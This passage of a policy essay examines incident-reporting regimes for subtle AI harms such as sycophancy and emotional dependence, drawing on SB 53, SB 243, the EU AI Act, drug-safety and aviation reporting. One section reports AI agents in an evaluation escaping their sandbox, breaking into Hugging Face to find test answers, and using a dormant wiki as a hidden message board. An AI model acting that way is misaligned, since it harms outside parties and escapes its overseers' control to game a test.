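This definition is broader than SB 53's but even less suited to subtle harms. A flattering chatbot has not escaped anyone's control, because it is talking to its intended user in a way that its training rewarded.

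### How the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the safety filters that normally stop them switched off. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. KQED reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetched software for them, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, and Mission Local reports that about 700 agents took part.

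At a hearing on August 10, a California official said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The breach had not killed or injured anyone. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, even though the models had left the evaluation and attacked a real company.

OpenAI notified the European authorities, but lawyers and consultants disagree about whether it had to. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks the breach was reportable but future ones may not be. The answer was clearer for a related episode, in which OpenAI's agents used a dormant German-language wiki as a message board. Hennis concludes that this led to none of the Act's four outcomes. OpenAI officials reportedly knew about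 it for weeks before journalists revealed it.

The breach became public even though it fell outside California's reporting rule. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and published an account on July 16, and OpenAI later acknowledged that its models were responsible. Subtle harms usually lack a victim so able to detect and publicize them. Hugging Face had security staff and a company blog, whereas someone who has grown dependent on a chatbot may see nothing wrong.

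By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Researchers also proposed changes. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a think tank on AI governance, makes seven recommendations to policymakers:

- require reports of near misses;
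- include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
- make it easier to tell which agent did what;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- test "safe harbor" rules, which protect companies that report early and candidly;
- make developers plan and carry out repairs, and share the lessons across the industry.

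These changes would have brought the Hugging Face breach within the rules, but only some of them would help with subtle harms. Preserved data and protection for candid reports would be useful for almost any kind of harm. Near misses are a harder case. An agent that reaches the internet and is stopped there has clearly had a near miss, but for sycophancy the equivalent might be every flattering reply that a user ignored.

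In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of a memo from Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, Matias and Zhang (2026) criticize the focus on the largest models. They argue that a system's risk depends more on its autonomy, its tools and the setting where people use it than on the computing power used to train it. They also want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, because the developer of an openly released model cannot see what happens after others deploy it. Both points apply well to companion apps. A small model that plays a devoted partner could foster more dependence than a large one that writes software.

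Matias and Zhang also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting. They propose infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, common standards for writing and analyzing reports, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. Without common standards, two companies could describe the same behavior so differently that nobody could compare their reports.

### Seven choices in designing a reporting system

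Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power, medicines and pesticides. They found seven dimensions on which systems differ. They do not recommend one setting for every purpose, but their framework can be applied to subtle harms:

| Dimension | Main options | A choice that would suit subtle harms |
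|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding someone accountable | Learning, with a separate route for accountability |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments | Companies, users and clinicians, reporting to a body that does not punish |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety and rights, since manipulation can affect both |
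| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Measured patterns of harm as well as single cases |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for company totals, voluntary for individuals |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, so that investigators can ask questions |
| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Published totals and audits of how companies produce them |

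A reporting system's goal affects most of its other design choices. Wei and Heim explain that few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are less willing to describe their mistakes. A regulator could therefore run two channels, one for candid accounts that the regulator could not use as grounds for a penalty and one for complaints and violations.

Different reporters also see different parts of a problem. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that American aviation authorities learn of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff alone supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. For a dependent chatbot user, the company might know about the hours of use, a sister about the canceled visits, and a doctor about the insomnia, but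 none of them could describe the whole harm.

### How drug safety finds a signal without proving the cause

Drug regulators have long collected reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers, who do not have to prove that the drug was responsible. Analysts look for drugs and symptoms that are reported together more often than expected, and then investigate those combinations by other means.

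A standard tool is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of a product's reports that mention a certain problem with the share for all other products. An invented database of chatbot reports shows how it works:

| | Emotional dependence | Other problems | Total | Share mentioning dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App A | 40 | 360 | 400 | 10% |
| All other chatbots | 72 | 3,528 | 3,600 | 2% |

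The ratio is 10% divided by 2%, or 5. Drug analysts often consider a ratio of at least 2 worth investigating if there are at least three cases and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so App A would qualify.

The calculation does not require the number of users. If App A had ten times as many users and ten times as many reports of every kind, the ratio would still be 5. This makes the calculation attractive for studying chatbots, whose developers publish little about how much people use them. But for the same reason, a ratio of 5 does not mean that App A's users are five times as likely to become dependent.

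The ratio can also change while dependence stays the same. If App A fixed its billing system and other complaints fell from 360 to 160, dependence would make up 20% of its reports and the ratio would rise to 10. If a news story instead doubled the reports of dependence from 40 to 80, the ratio would rise to about 9. Drug regulators face both problems, so they treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate further.

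A more serious difficulty is that chatbots have no good comparison group. A drug database covers thousands of medicines that work in different ways, so a liver problem caused by one of them stands out. There are few chatbots, and they are similar to one another. If dependence made up 10% of the reports for every chatbot, the ratio would be 1, and analysts would see no signal of a harm that affected users of all of them. It might help to compare chatbots with video games or social media, or to compare each version of a chatbot with the one before it.

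To make it possible to compare model versions, the company would have to attach the version to each report automatically, because users can't reliably tell which one they used. A patient can usually read a drug's name and dose on the packet, but a chatbot's developer can change the model without telling anyone, and two users of the same app may be talking to different models.

Side-effect reporting also relies on somebody noticing the side effect. Patients can easily recognize a rash as a problem, but AI users may not recognize a harmful conversation as one. Anthropic's usage study found that people rated conversations with disempowerment potential above average. Mandatory company reports could partly compensate for harms that users don't report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers, who are legally required to report, submit 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's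 central database.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States has received more than two million reports since 1975. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude can report the mistake to NASA, which runs the system but does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the Federal Aviation Administration, the regulator, generally cannot use the report to punish the pilot. There are exceptions, but pilots trust this protection enough to report hazards that regulators would not otherwise hear about.

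A similar confidential channel could suit employees of AI companies. The expert testers who had doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update could have used one to report them to an outside body. If testers at three companies had reported similar doubts in the same year, that body could have warned the industry about training on user ratings.

Wei and Heim are cautious about copying the system. American railroads tried, also with NASA as the neutral party, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those later left because they thought the program ineffective. AI developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programs, but employees of AI developers have almost none.

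The aviation system's offer of immunity in exchange for reports would also be a weaker incentive for chatbots. A pilot knows that a mistake has occurred and has a license to protect, so immunity is useful. A chatbot's user has broken no rule and so has no need for immunity. An engineer might want protection from an employer or a lawsuit, but may have seen only a small change in average session length, without knowing whether it reflected enjoyment or dependence.

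### Regular totals for harms that produce no event

A law could require large chatbot operators to publish the same few measurements every quarter, whether or not anything had gone wrong. To measure emotional dependence, an operator might draw a random sample of users, apply a fixed definition to their conversations, and report the share who showed signs of dependence. SB 243 and SB 53 already require regular reports of this kind, but on narrower subjects.

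Reporting each case separately would be impractical. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened attachment implied about 1.2 million people a week. If the company had to file a report on each of them, a regulator would receive about two reports every second. A random sample of one million users would contain about 1,500 such people, enough to estimate the share to within about 5% of its value, not counting errors made by the software that classifies the conversations.

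Those errors could be far larger than 5%, so operators would need to measure and report them too. Separate figures for minors and for the 1% of users with the heaviest use would also help, because an average over all users can hide severe effects on a few.

Totals of this kind would show how common a sign of harm was and how fast it was changing, without identifying anyone, but they would not show that the chatbot had caused it. If an operator changed a feature for a randomly chosen half of its users and reported the same measurement for both halves, the difference would be good evidence of the feature's effect. Companies already run such comparisons to see which features people use more.

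### Reports from users and clinicians for detection

People tend to complain to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26% to the manufacturer and 10% to a government agency. A form inside the chatbot would therefore probably collect far more reports than a regulator's website. Since 2023, China has required generative AI services to provide channels for users' reports.

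Reports made through the form would have to reach somebody. Allan Brooks thought he had made a complaint through ChatGPT, but nobody received it. A law could require operators to give each report a reference number and to send an outside body a copy of each report, or at least a monthly count by category.

An operator could also survey users who have not complained. Each month, it might ask a random sample two questions, such as whether they had tried and failed to cut down their use, and whether they were seeing friends less. Someone who would never file a complaint might answer honestly. But the most attached users may be the least willing to answer honestly, and those whose beliefs have drifted may see no problem, so the survey could supplement measurements from conversations but not replace them.

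Clinicians can add information that neither the user nor the operator has, such as a patient's earlier illnesses and medication. A short form could ask which chatbot the patient used, when the symptoms began and what else had changed around then. Consistent questions would also help to separate a real rise in problems from doctors' growing awareness of them, since analysts could compare the number of patients who reported a problem with the number asked.

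### Preserved logs for attribution

When a harm comes to light, investigators need a transcript of the conversation and a record of the conditions that produced it. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, for example, the chatbot's dangerous advice depended on its stored notes about the user. A useful log would therefore include the model version, the system prompt, any memory of the user, and any safety warnings from the company's software.

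Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies that fear lawsuits may deliberately produce fewer records. GovAI's proposal to specify which data developers must preserve would remove that option. Under a related rule in Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause of an incident.

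Privacy is the main objection to preserving chats, which could leak or be used against the people who wrote them. A law could therefore limit preservation to cases where a user, clinician or court requests it, but some evidence of slow harms would then disappear before anyone knew it mattered. Keeping the technical record (version, settings and warnings) longer than the text would save part of that evidence with much less risk to users.

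### Version numbers for drift and usage totals for exposure

Definitions will have to change as researchers learn more, so operators should label each published figure with the version they used. When the definition changes, the operator can apply both versions to the same conversations for one quarter. Suppose the rate of dependence that quarter is 0.15% under the old definition and 0.30% under the new one, and a year later it is 0.33% under the new one. The overlap makes it clear that the new definition counts twice as many cases and that dependence rose by about a tenth. Without the overlap, the rate would appear to have more than doubled.

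The same rule should cover the software that applies the definition, because a company can change the results just as much by replacing its classifier as by changing the written definition.

Usage totals are simpler. An operator could publish its active users, conversations and hours of use, by age group and by country or state. In the earlier example, SB 243 referrals rose from 10,000 to 20,000, but if the operator's users had grown from one million to four million, the rate would have fallen from 10 to 5 referrals per 1,000 users. Companies may object that these numbers reveal business secrets, but many already announce their user totals when the figures are favorable. Delaying publication by three months, or rounding to the nearest 100,000, would protect most of what a competitor could use.

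### Over-reporting, burden and gaming

A low reporting threshold can make useful reports hard to find. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents had caused no harm, and another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. They note that near misses are valuable for learning because they are so common, but that ordinary product complaints can overwhelm a reporting system. For subtle harms, it makes sense to report common signs as totals and reserve individual reports for cases with a serious consequence or an unusual pattern.

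Reporting also costs money, which would burden small companies most. Exempting them also makes statistical sense, because their apps may have too few affected users to show a trend. If 0.15% of an app's 5,000 users were dependent, that would be seven or eight people, perhaps few enough to identify. But small companion apps may be the riskiest products, so an exempt operator should still have to accept complaints and preserve the logs of serious cases.

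Overlapping rules add to the reporting burden. Wei and Heim cite figures showing that 22 US federal agencies had at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of them duplicative. Under SB 53, California can avoid such duplication by accepting compliance with a federal reporting standard in place of its own. A common form for chatbot totals would also make the results comparable.

Fear of lawsuits may discourage candid reporting more than cost does. Hoefer points out that a report on what failed, and when the company knew it, would be as useful to a plaintiff as to a safety researcher. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. A safe harbor could likewise encourage AI companies to report, but families such as the Raines would reasonably ask why a company's account of their child's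 death should be kept out of court. A narrower rule could protect only the voluntary report and leave the chat logs, internal emails and test results available to both sides.

Companies could also comply with a reporting rule while defeating its purpose. When some American states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, companies did not report breaches where the thief had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole. An operator that had to report user dependence might tune its classifier to detect less of it, or steer users away from the phrases it searched for.

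Regulators could use invented conversations to test how well an operator's software detects signs of dependence. They might send the operator 1,000 conversations, half of which show such signs, and check how many of those 500 the software finds. An operator whose software found 450 would deserve more trust than one whose software found 200, even if the first operator had published a higher rate of dependence. Regulators would need to replace the test conversations regularly, because a company could train its software to recognize them.

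SB 243 would be an easy place to start, since its first reports are not due until July 2027. If California also required each operator to report how many people used its companion chatbot and which version of its detection method it used, the public could at least calculate a referral rate and see when the method changed. The reports would still miss dependence, since the state and the operators would first have to agree on how to define it.
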